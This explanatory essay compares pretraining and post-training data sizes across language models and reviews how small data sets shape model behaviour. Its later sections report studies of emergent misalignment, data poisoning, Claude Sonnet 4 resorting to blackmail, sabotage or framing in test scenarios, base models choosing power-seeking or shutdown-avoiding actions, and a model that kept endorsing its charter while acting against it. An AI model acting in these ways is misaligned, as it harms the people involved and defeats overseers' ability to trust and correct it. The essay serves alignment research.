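OpenAI gave the size of GPT-3's corpus in 2020, but in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 it withheld the details of the training data, citing competition and safety. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes the kinds of data used in pretraining and post-training but gives no amount for either.

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released a different kind of figure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how well they predict text, and proposed that developers use it to set shared safety limits. Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. The essay describes the training data only as "a very large corpus".

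Two weeks later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) did the same for Anthropic. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It therefore cannot be used to estimate the amount of post-training data.

It reveals little about the amount of pretraining data either. The standard formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues extended to cover repeats, is

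$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Even someone who knew all the constants could not work out $D$ from $L$ without knowing $N$. A small model with a lot of data and a large model with less can have the same loss.

The constants also change when a developer improves its data or methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on code from the company's own codebase. Since early 2026, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. More text, larger models, better training methods or a corpus with more code in it could all have contributed.

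Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes regular reporting on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. The proposal doesn't cover data size, but a breakdown of computing power between pretraining and post-training would still be useful because it would show post-training's share of compute.

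### What the disclosure rules ask for

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and developers use it to report the total amount of text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion.

The template's middle range spans a factor of 10,000. GPT-3 and Olmo 3 would both fall into it, although Olmo 3's corpus is about twenty times as large. Nemotron 3 Ultra would be in the top range with or without its 70 billion SFT tokens. The template also combines all stages into one total, so even an exact figure would not give the ratio of post-training to pretraining data.

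California's AB 2013, a training-data transparency law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose the number of data points in their data sets, but allows general ranges. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, but it does not require separate totals for each stage. A data point might be a web page, a conversation or a single preference label, so adding them together would repeat the problem of counting InstructGPT's examples.

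Voluntary disclosure has not supplied the missing figures. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score AI companies on how much they make public. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

### How much can compute reveal?

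Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit on training compute. According to Kaplan, it trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than $10^{26}$ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the remark that many "used considerably less" and reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. The limit may not apply to every model, and the largest may have used more.

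At six operations per parameter per token, the limit on the number of training tokens is

$$T \leq \frac{10^{26}}{6N}$$

Here $N$ should be the number of active parameters, because many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. Anthropic does not publish this number, so the table includes several possible values.

| Hypothetical active parameters | Most tokens that $10^{26}$ operations allow |
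|---|---|
| 30 billion | 556 trillion |
| 100 billion | 167 trillion |
| 300 billion | 56 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion |

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the limit is five times the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain its larger V4 model, so it would rule out very few plausible corpora.

The limit is also consistent with almost any division of compute between the stages. Suppose that this hypothetical model used all $10^{26}$ operations and that half went to reinforcement learning. Pretraining would then cover 83 trillion tokens. At eight operations per parameter for each token that the model both generates and learns from, reinforcement learning would cover another 62 trillion, or 75% of the pretraining total. If reinforcement learning took only 1% of the operations, that figure would be about 0.8%. The public statement about $10^{26}$ operations would be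 the same in both cases.

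## How has the ratio changed over time?

SFT data has grown much faster than pretraining data since 2022. InstructGPT's SFT processed one token for every 26,000 tokens of pretraining, or one for every 3,300 in OpenAI's longer baseline run. Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT processed one for every 285. The SFT share rose between 11-fold and 92-fold in a little over four years, depending on which OpenAI run is used for comparison. The rise was uneven, and human-written demonstrations grew more slowly than pretraining data.

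The table has one model for each generation and leaves out preference training, reinforcement learning and distillation. The Llama 3.1 row assumes a single pass over the SFT data.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | SFT examples | SFT tokens processed | SFT share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 300 billion | 12,725 | 11.5 to 92 million | 0.004% to 0.03% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | 27,540 | Probably about 15 million; at most 226 million | Probably 0.0007%; at most 0.01% |
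| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 18 to 25 million | 15 to 21 billion | 0.10% to 0.14% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 5.93 trillion | 2.27 million | 45.4 billion | 0.77% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 20 trillion | Over 9 million | 70 billion | 0.35% |

Between the first and last rows, pretraining grew 67-fold. SFT grew 764-fold from OpenAI's sixteen-epoch baseline, or about 6,115-fold from the two-epoch run that led to InstructGPT itself. If $A$ is the number of SFT tokens processed and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, the share grew by

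$$\frac{S_{2026}}{S_{2022}} = \frac{A_{2026}/A_{2022}}{T_{2026}/T_{2022}}$$

which is $764/66.7 \approx 11$ for the baseline and $6{,}115/66.7 \approx 92$ for InstructGPT. The second figure is the better one for the assistant OpenAI released.

Pretraining data roughly doubled each year over the six years from GPT-3 to Ultra, while SFT tokens grew five- to eightfold a year from 2022. Most of the growth in SFT came from adding examples. Ultra had at least 700 times as many examples as InstructGPT, and its examples were at most 17 times as long on average.

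### An uneven rise

Llama 2's SFT share was at most about 0.01%, which is below the upper estimate for InstructGPT and probably below the lower one too. This apparent dip in 2023 results from counting only SFT, because Meta had moved its effort from demonstrations to comparisons. Adding all the tokens the reward models processed, including the prompt repeated with each response, raises Llama 2's share to about 0.11%. It raises the share for InstructGPT's two-epoch run from 0.004% to roughly 0.02% or 0.03%, if the ranked responses were about as long as the demonstrations for customers' prompts.

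The change from 2023 to 2024 depends on which model represents 2024. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the SFT share grew at least eightfold in a year, as Meta began generating examples with its own models. Tulu 3, also from 2024, used 939,344 examples on top of Meta's base models. If those examples were as long as Llama 3.1's, one pass over them would equal about 0.005% of the pretraining data. A table with Tulu 3 in place of Llama 3.1 would show no clear rise until 2025.

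Ultra processed more SFT tokens than Olmo 3 Think, but its share is less than half as large because its pretraining was more than three times as long. The fall between the last two rows is therefore poor evidence that the ratio is now declining.

The Allen Institute for AI has published enough about its successive models to compare them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 939,104 prompts in the SFT set for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which covers a later model with a different architecture, lists 2,153,716 examples in the Instruct data that model shares with Olmo 3. Those examples average about 790 tokens each. If OLMo 2's examples were about that long, its set held roughly 0.75 billion tokens. Olmo 3 Instruct's set is a little over twice that size, and Olmo 3 Think's is thirty times that size.

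The institute's SFT share almost certainly rose between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 Think, and long reasoning traces account for most of the increase. The share would have stayed level only if OLMo 2 had been pretrained on about 200 billion tokens, fewer than GPT-3 was.

The ratio has since levelled off. Olmo Hybrid's reasoning SFT used 47.6 billion tokens, or 0.8% of the about 6 trillion used in pretraining. The number of examples grew by 29%, from 2.27 million to 2.93 million, but the number of tokens grew by only 5%. The main change was new reasoning data for tool use, much of which the institute included three times. If all 664,000 additional examples come from data included three times, only about 220,000 of them are unique.

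### Human labels and safety examples

The trend is different for human-written data, which has shrunk relative to pretraining data. InstructGPT had 42 human demonstrations per billion pretraining tokens and Llama 2 had 14. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, had about one. Models generated nearly all the responses in the SFT sets of Olmo 3 Think and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The fall from 42 to 14 may reflect longer demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors' answers averaged about 44 tokens. If Meta's annotators wrote answers as long as the model responses they compared, which averaged 234 tokens, human-written text rose from 0.00018% to 0.00032% of the pretraining data.

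The trend changes again when human judgments are counted along with demonstrations. If each of InstructGPT's rankings counts as one label, it had about 150 demonstrations and judgments per billion pretraining tokens. Llama 2 had about 720, the first Llama 3 models about 670, and Nemotron-4 340B about 2. But Meta counted judgments in pairs, and splitting InstructGPT's rankings into pairs raises its figure to between 700 and 4,000. Counted that way, the amount of human judgment per pretraining token may never have risen.

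Comparisons from any source have also become scarcer relative to pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues used 150,000 pairs for the smaller Olmo 3 Think model and 260,000 for Olmo 3 Instruct, or 25 and 44 pairs per billion pretraining tokens. Llama 2 used about 700 per billion. The difference is much smaller when measured in tokens because the Think responses are longer. The Think pairs equal up to 0.08% of pretraining tokens, compared with 0.11% for Llama 2's comparisons.

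Safety examples are more relevant to the concern behind the ratio, but their trend is hard to establish. OpenAI labeled 0.9% of InstructGPT's SFT prompts as containing sensitive content. That is about 115 examples, or 0.4 per billion pretraining tokens. Ultra has about 7 safety examples per billion pretraining tokens, or 2 without translations, and Olmo 3 Think has about 15.

However, 6.9% of InstructGPT's ranked prompts also had sensitive content. Including them gives about 8 examples per billion, as many as in Ultra's SFT. A full comparison would also need to include Ultra's safety tasks in reinforcement learning, and a prompt with sensitive content is not quite the same as a safety example.

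### Published estimates of growth

Epoch AI estimates that training sets for language models grow 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would have grown from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to about 770 trillion in six years, nearly forty times Ultra's total.

Growth since GPT-3 has been slower than the estimate, which covers a longer period. Epoch AI's table runs from 2010, when some models trained on less than a million words, to August 2025. GPT-3's entry is 370 billion and Qwen3's is 36 trillion, a 97-fold increase in five years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The entry for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is much larger, at 150 trillion, but seems to be inferred from training compute. A smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day has an entry of 23 trillion.

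The table also mixes words with tokens. It lists Nemotron-4 340B at 6.8 trillion, although NVIDIA reported 9 trillion tokens. According to a note in its separate table of open models, Epoch AI converted every four tokens to three words. Llama 3.1's entry of 16 trillion is in tokens. GPT-3's entry of 370 billion is close to its 499-billion-token corpus converted to words, so measured in tokens, the data grew 72-fold from GPT-3 to Qwen3, or about 2.4-fold a year.

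Our World in Data (2026), which publishes Epoch AI's figures, explains that these entries count each data point once, however often training repeats it. They therefore measure something slightly different from the pretraining totals in the series.

*Trends in training dataset sizes*, an earlier analysis of more than 200 models, estimated that language datasets grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold. The yearly doubling from GPT-3 to Ultra falls between the two published rates. SFT data grew faster than either, at five- to eightfold a year.

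The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that compute for training frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but it gives no growth rate for data. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so if developers increased both at the same rate, data would have grown by a factor of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ a year. This is only a rough check, because the ratio of parameters to tokens has varied widely.

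None of these rates separates pretraining from post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* compares the two, but only for two models from 2025, so it can't show a trend. In its totals, post-training makes up a larger share of the data for Olmo 3 than for SmolLM3, but the order reverses when counting unique tokens.

### Would other models show the same rise?

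The first and last figures in the series come from OpenAI and NVIDIA, so part of the change could reflect differences between the two companies. But the SFT share also rose within individual organizations, at Meta between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and at the Allen Institute between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 Think.

The ratio also rose in NVIDIA's models. From Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024 to Ultra in June 2026, pretraining data grew from 9 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, while SFT data grew from one million examples to more than nine million, a fourfold rise in examples per pretraining token. If Nemotron-4's examples were as long as Llama 3.1's, the ratio of SFT tokens to pretraining tokens rose almost fortyfold.

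The choice of model within a family affects the ratio nearly as much as the choice of company. Olmo 3 Instruct's own SFT share is 0.06%, compared with 0.77% for Olmo 3 Think, although both start from the same base model. In a series limited to assistants that answer without visible reasoning, the ratio would rise much less, and might have fallen since Llama 3.1.

The lack of data on closed models is a larger gap. The first row of the table comes from OpenAI, but a year later the company withheld the details of GPT-4's training data, so the table cannot show how OpenAI's ratio changed over time. Epoch AI's figure of 4.9 trillion for GPT-4 is an outside estimate.

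The open models could differ systematically from closed ones. The Allen Institute and NVIDIA built much of their SFT data by having other companies' models solve problems, which makes long examples cheap to produce. A company with the strongest model has no better model to generate its examples and may rely more on reinforcement learning. Its SFT share could then be lower than Ultra's even if its total post-training share were higher.

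Leaving out reinforcement learning exaggerates the growth, because InstructGPT's rollouts were large compared with its SFT data. With rollouts included, InstructGPT's post-training data was at most 0.10% of the size of its pretraining data. Ultra's SFT data alone gives a ratio more than three times as high, before counting any rollouts. Compute also suggests a rise. DeepSeek said post-training for V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining, while InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 1.6%.

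### How much depends on the unit?

The table compares InstructGPT with the two recent reasoning models. The compute row assumes that the later models' compute was proportional to their tokens. InstructGPT's figure probably includes a lot of padding.

| Measure, relative to pretraining | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples per billion tokens | 42 | 383 | Over 450 | At least 9-fold |
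| Unique SFT tokens | 0.0019% | 0.38% | At most 0.35% | About 200-fold for Olmo |
| SFT response tokens, each counted once | 0.0002% | Up to 0.38% | – | Up to 2,000-fold |
| SFT tokens processed, from the 2-epoch run | 0.004% | 0.77% | 0.35% | 92- to 200-fold |
| SFT tokens processed, from the 16-epoch baseline | 0.03% | 0.77% | 0.35% | 11- to 25-fold |
| SFT compute, from the 16-epoch baseline | 0.13% | About 0.77% | About 0.35% | 3- to 6-fold |
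| SFT and reinforcement learning tokens | At most 0.10% | About 0.9% | At least 0.35% | At least 3-fold |

Wherever the figures allow a comparison, the ratio of post-training to pretraining data is higher for recent reasoning models than for InstructGPT. The size of the increase is much less certain, ranging from about threefold to as much as 2,000-fold. A claim that post-training has grown "a hundredfold" relative to pretraining therefore needs a unit, a training stage and a starting point.

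SFT data also remains below 1% of pretraining data in every row that gives a percentage. That result depends on what counts as pretraining. Counting the SFT-style data in Ultra's pretraining corpus as SFT instead raises Ultra's SFT share to about 18%. It would also make the rise since InstructGPT larger, because GPT-3's corpus had no such category.

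## Does a smaller data set have a smaller effect on behaviour?

A smaller data set often does not have a smaller effect. OpenAI's 12,725 demonstrations produced a better assistant than about 900,000 examples from public collections, and in a 2026 experiment 164 examples reversed a preference that a model had learned from 190 million tokens. But a small set can also teach good behaviour that doesn't carry over to a new setting, as one would expect if smaller sets had smaller effects. In most of these experiments, the content of the data and what the model could already do mattered more than the number of tokens.

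### InstructGPT and the larger public sets

Besides training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language benchmarks into instructions. FLAN had 1.2 million examples, and T0 had 96 million, of which they used about a million. They scored successive versions of each model with their own reward model and kept the highest-scoring one. In both cases, that version had trained on 896,000 examples.

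Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. The SFT baseline is a better test of size because, unlike InstructGPT, it had not been through reinforcement learning. It was trained only on the demonstrations, one-seventieth as many examples as the FLAN and T0 models each had. Even so, contractors preferred the FLAN model's answers to the baseline's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8%.

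Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the content of the public sets, which are full of tasks a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. More of the same data would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward score levelled off after 400,000 examples.

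The comparison favoured OpenAI's data, because the test prompts came from the same service as many of the training prompts, though from different customers. The FLAN and T0 sets were larger by some measures, but OpenAI's model received more updates. It had about 25,000 over sixteen passes through the demonstrations, while the FLAN model had 14,000 and the T0 model 7,000 because their batches were larger. The result is good evidence that relevant examples work better than irrelevant ones, but weaker evidence that less training works better than more.

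InstructGPT also followed kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data, which was more than 96% English and contained little code. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT could also explain what a list in a short program was for. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeded. They note that it often answered foreign-language instructions in English.

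Other gaps in InstructGPT's training data did show up in its behaviour. Few training prompts contained a false premise, and when a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise.

### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-65B on exactly 1,000 examples. Three-quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The examples totalled about 750,000 tokens, or one for every 1.9 million tokens of LLaMA's pretraining data.

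Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. LIMA also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as support for what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small data set is enough because the model has little left to learn.

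"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared training sets of 2,000 examples each on a smaller model. Questions from Stack Exchange, which cover many kinds of request, worked better than wikiHow articles, which all explain how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples without more variety brought little improvement. But in the full-sized model, adding 30 sample dialogues greatly improved its ability to hold a conversation over several turns.

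However, human preference may be a misleading test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same questions, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%, because LIMA's examples had taught the model to write answers that looked good.

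Across four kinds of task, Raghavendra and colleagues found that performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Each tenfold increase in data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, $10^{1/b}$. When they sorted the models' mistakes by type, they found that 100 examples fixed most errors of format, while errors of reasoning kept falling as they added more. The superficial reading of LIMA seems right for format and wrong for skills such as mathematics.

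For safety, it matters whether good conduct is more like a format or more like a skill. LIMA offers a little evidence. Of its 1,000 training examples, 13 declined a harmful request in whole or in part and explained why. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. Thirteen examples were apparently enough to teach the form of a refusal, but they taught much less of the judgment needed to recognize a disguised request.

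### Selecting an ability or teaching one

The hypothesis needs a precise definition before anyone can test it properly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* supplies one by asking how short a program can be and still make a given model perform a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $P_\theta$ a program that can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small adapter. If a short program can reach $\delta$, the model must already contain most of what the task requires.

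Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were sometimes enough for strong results in mathematics, translation and instruction following. This fits an earlier finding in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that careful prompting, without fine-tuning, removes much of the difference between base and fine-tuned models.

But the 2026 experiments also show that post-training has a large effect. Base models typically needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best performance, whereas post-trained models reached the same level with far shorter ones. Post-training thus made it easy to use abilities that were hard to reach in the base model. Also, 151 kilobytes is the size of only the finished program, and finding that program may take much more data than it contains.

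Sometimes the pretrained model lacks the ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that in models with 8 billion parameters, the simplest reasoning that links two facts began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining. Short fine-tuning could not add such skills afterwards. Training all the parameters worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining, which made it effectively more pretraining.

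Small data sets therefore seem able to have a large effect on behaviour when they select something the model has already learned. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training shapes behaviour by selecting a character, which would also explain why a small amount of bad data can do so much harm.

### Small sets with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a few thousand narrow examples, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) uses a version of the emergent misalignment test that checks for harmful advice, made-up facts and power-seeking statements, among other things.

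Tice and colleagues report that later work also found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training. They tried to prevent it by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, but this failed. Inoculation prompting has been more successful. It gives the bad behaviour an explicit context during training, such as an instruction to behave that way, so that the model carries less of the behaviour over to other situations.

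Inoculation adds only a few words to each example, so it hardly changes the size of the data set. The breadth of the effect must therefore depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. Insecure code suggests a careless or hostile assistant if the user asked for working code, but an obedient one if the user asked for insecure code.

Good behaviour learned in training can also spread to new areas. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and the gains persisted when testers pressured the models to misbehave.

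Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that the number of harmful documents needed to implant a behaviour stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. A corpus ten times larger therefore does not need ten times as many harmful documents, as it would if their influence depended on their share of the corpus.

For that kind of behaviour, the absolute number of documents is a better measure than the ratio of one data set to another. The finding may not extend to general traits such as honesty. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of data is enough to influence a model's alignment.

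### When good conduct stays narrow

The best evidence for the argument from data size comes from Anthropic's attempts to fix Claude 4, whose chat-based safety training had not carried over to agent tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that gave the model a goal and a chance to advance it by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different data sets and repeated the tests.

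| Added training data | Tokens | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI's ethical reasoning in its responses | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

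The first data set contained about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in nearly the right situation, and it barely helped. A data set of about the same size that included the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. The advice data matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as many tokens, even though it consisted of ordinary chats in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma.

The result depended on the quality of the advice. Anthropic had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, close to the starting rate.

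Training on situations close to the test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. By that measure it looked about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

Small increases in variety also helped. In one experiment, Anthropic took its existing reinforcement learning tasks on harmful requests, added descriptions of software tools and varied the opening instructions more. The requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent scenarios improved faster than with the original tasks.

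These results support the coverage part of the argument. So does the fact that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But the remedy was a surprisingly small amount of better and more varied data.

### Documents about AI in pretraining

If what the base model learned determines the assistant's behaviour where post-training doesn't, changing what the base model learns should change the assistant. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including mid-training. In one version they removed most text about AI. In two others they added synthetic stories, articles and papers, equal to about 1% of the corpus, in which AI systems behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

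They then asked each base model to act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. There were two sets of these questions, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in only the first set.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
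|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of SFT and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus (9% of the time, compared with 34%).

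This supports the idea that pretraining has a lasting effect on behaviour, but it is weak evidence about the effect of data set size. The added documents came to 5.5 billion tokens, more than all of the SFT data. They were also closer to the test in subject, because the test was about deception and power-seeking, while much of the safety data in post-training was about toxic content and dangerous requests.

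After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. This is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI systems described in their training data. Training on descriptions of misconduct may have made misconduct easier to correct in post-training.

OpenAI repeated the experiment on a model the size of its o4-mini, adding 340 million tokens of the same documents between pretraining and post-training. The post-training taught reasoning and included no safety data. On the two-choice questions, the documents still had the expected effect, though a smaller one. In more realistic chats, the model behaved as well as the untreated one or better after training on either kind of document, with little consistent difference between the two kinds. In agent tasks, neither kind made a clear difference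 on average.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AI in them behaves. It also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few.

Anthropic had more success. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning used tasks about avoiding harm, which would have strengthened the documents' effect. OpenAI's did not use such tasks, which may be why the two companies reached different conclusions.

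### How 164 examples overrode 190 million tokens

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* examines what happens when post-training contradicts the earlier documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules for choosing a crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest.

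When the researchers later made the two criteria conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. After this, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* gives the size of the changed examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, so the documents were at least 2,300 times as large.

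The comparison is less uneven than it sounds, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives and so favoured neither. All 164 examples that could distinguish the two motives favoured profit. They also came last and had the same format as the test.

In ordinary chats, the model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who checked only what it said about its principles would therefore have missed the reversal.

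The documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the model learned those five whether or not it had also been trained on documents about the charter. For the other two clauses, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53%, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. Most of these results come from a single training run each, in a deliberately simple invented setting.

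Li and colleagues found a more encouraging example of the same pattern. Two models with identical fine-tuning ended up with different values, depending on which model specification their earlier training documents described. In both studies, the earlier documents had the most influence where the later examples were consistent with more than one motive.

### Where more data stopped helping

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch and varied the amount of data at each stage. Most of their experiments used a model with one billion parameters, trained first on educational web pages, then on mathematical text, and finally on mathematics problems through SFT and reinforcement learning.

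| What varied | Range | Mathematics tests | Other reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 20 to 320 billion | Little gain after 80 billion | Some scores fell after 160 billion |
| Tokens of mathematical text | 2 to 42 billion | Rose until about 32 billion | Similar |
| Passes over 100,000 SFT examples | 1 to 32 | Levelled off at about 8 | Best at 2 to 4, then fell |
| Number of SFT examples, one pass | 50,000 to 400,000 | Rose throughout | Fluctuated and sometimes fell |
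| Passes over 100,000 reinforcement learning problems | 1 to 32 | Best at about 8 to 16 | Similar |

Qi and colleagues had the SFT model answer each mathematics problem sixteen times and took its most common answer. That answer was right 8% of the time after 20 billion tokens of pretraining, 15% after 80 billion and only 17% after 320 billion.

More SFT made the model better at the kind of problem it had practised and sometimes worse at others, so a larger post-training set does not always make learning more general. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, a 2026 mathematical analysis, finds that SFT works best with a few well-chosen, difficult examples and that too many can damage what the model learned in pretraining. It also finds that reinforcement learning keeps benefiting from more data if the tasks are not too hard.

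The effect of an SFT set also depended on the model's earlier training. After fine-tuning on the same 100,000 examples, the model solved 6% of problems on one mathematics test if it had not been trained on the mathematical text, and 19% if it had been trained on 50 billion tokens of it. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with ordinary web pages raised the score to 21%, apparently because this kept the model from losing general knowledge.

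In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, by contrast, more pretraining kept improving the results after SFT at each model size, across the whole range they tested. Their pretraining and post-training were both about chess, whereas Qi and colleagues used general web pages to prepare a model for mathematics. More pretraining may help for longer when it covers the same subject as the later training.

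### What else changed along with size

Few of these experiments changed only the amount of data, and timing is one of the hardest factors to separate from amount. Tice and colleagues got nearly the same result from 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI at the very end of base-model training as from 5.5 billion spread throughout. After post-training, the models chose the misaligned action 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively. Each token near the end apparently had about as much effect as ten spread through the run.

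The learning rate usually falls during training, which should weaken the effect of late data. But a new stage often raises it again, as mid-training did in Tice and colleagues' models. Data in that stage then produces larger updates to the model and also has the advantage of coming late.

The learning rate can also distort comparisons between amounts of pretraining. Saving copies of one model at several points in a long run takes the least compute, but the early copies are saved while the learning rate is still high and may perform worse for that reason alone. That would make the extra data look more valuable than it is. Qi and colleagues avoided this by training a separate model for each amount of data and lowering its learning rate fully.

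Larger data sets tend to contain more kinds of examples. LIMA separates variety from size by comparing equal numbers of examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, although the two sources also differ in other ways. With Anthropic's advice data, the smaller set even did as well as one 28 times its size.

A few experiments changed the amount of one kind of conduct data while keeping the rest much the same, and they found that size had some effect. Nearly tripling Anthropic's examples with ethical reasoning reduced misaligned behaviour from about 3% to about 1%. In the trading-clerk experiments, the researchers varied the amount of text in the earlier documents, up to a billion tokens for the largest model. Even large changes in that amount affected the clerk's choices less than changing which motive a small number of fine-tuning examples favoured.
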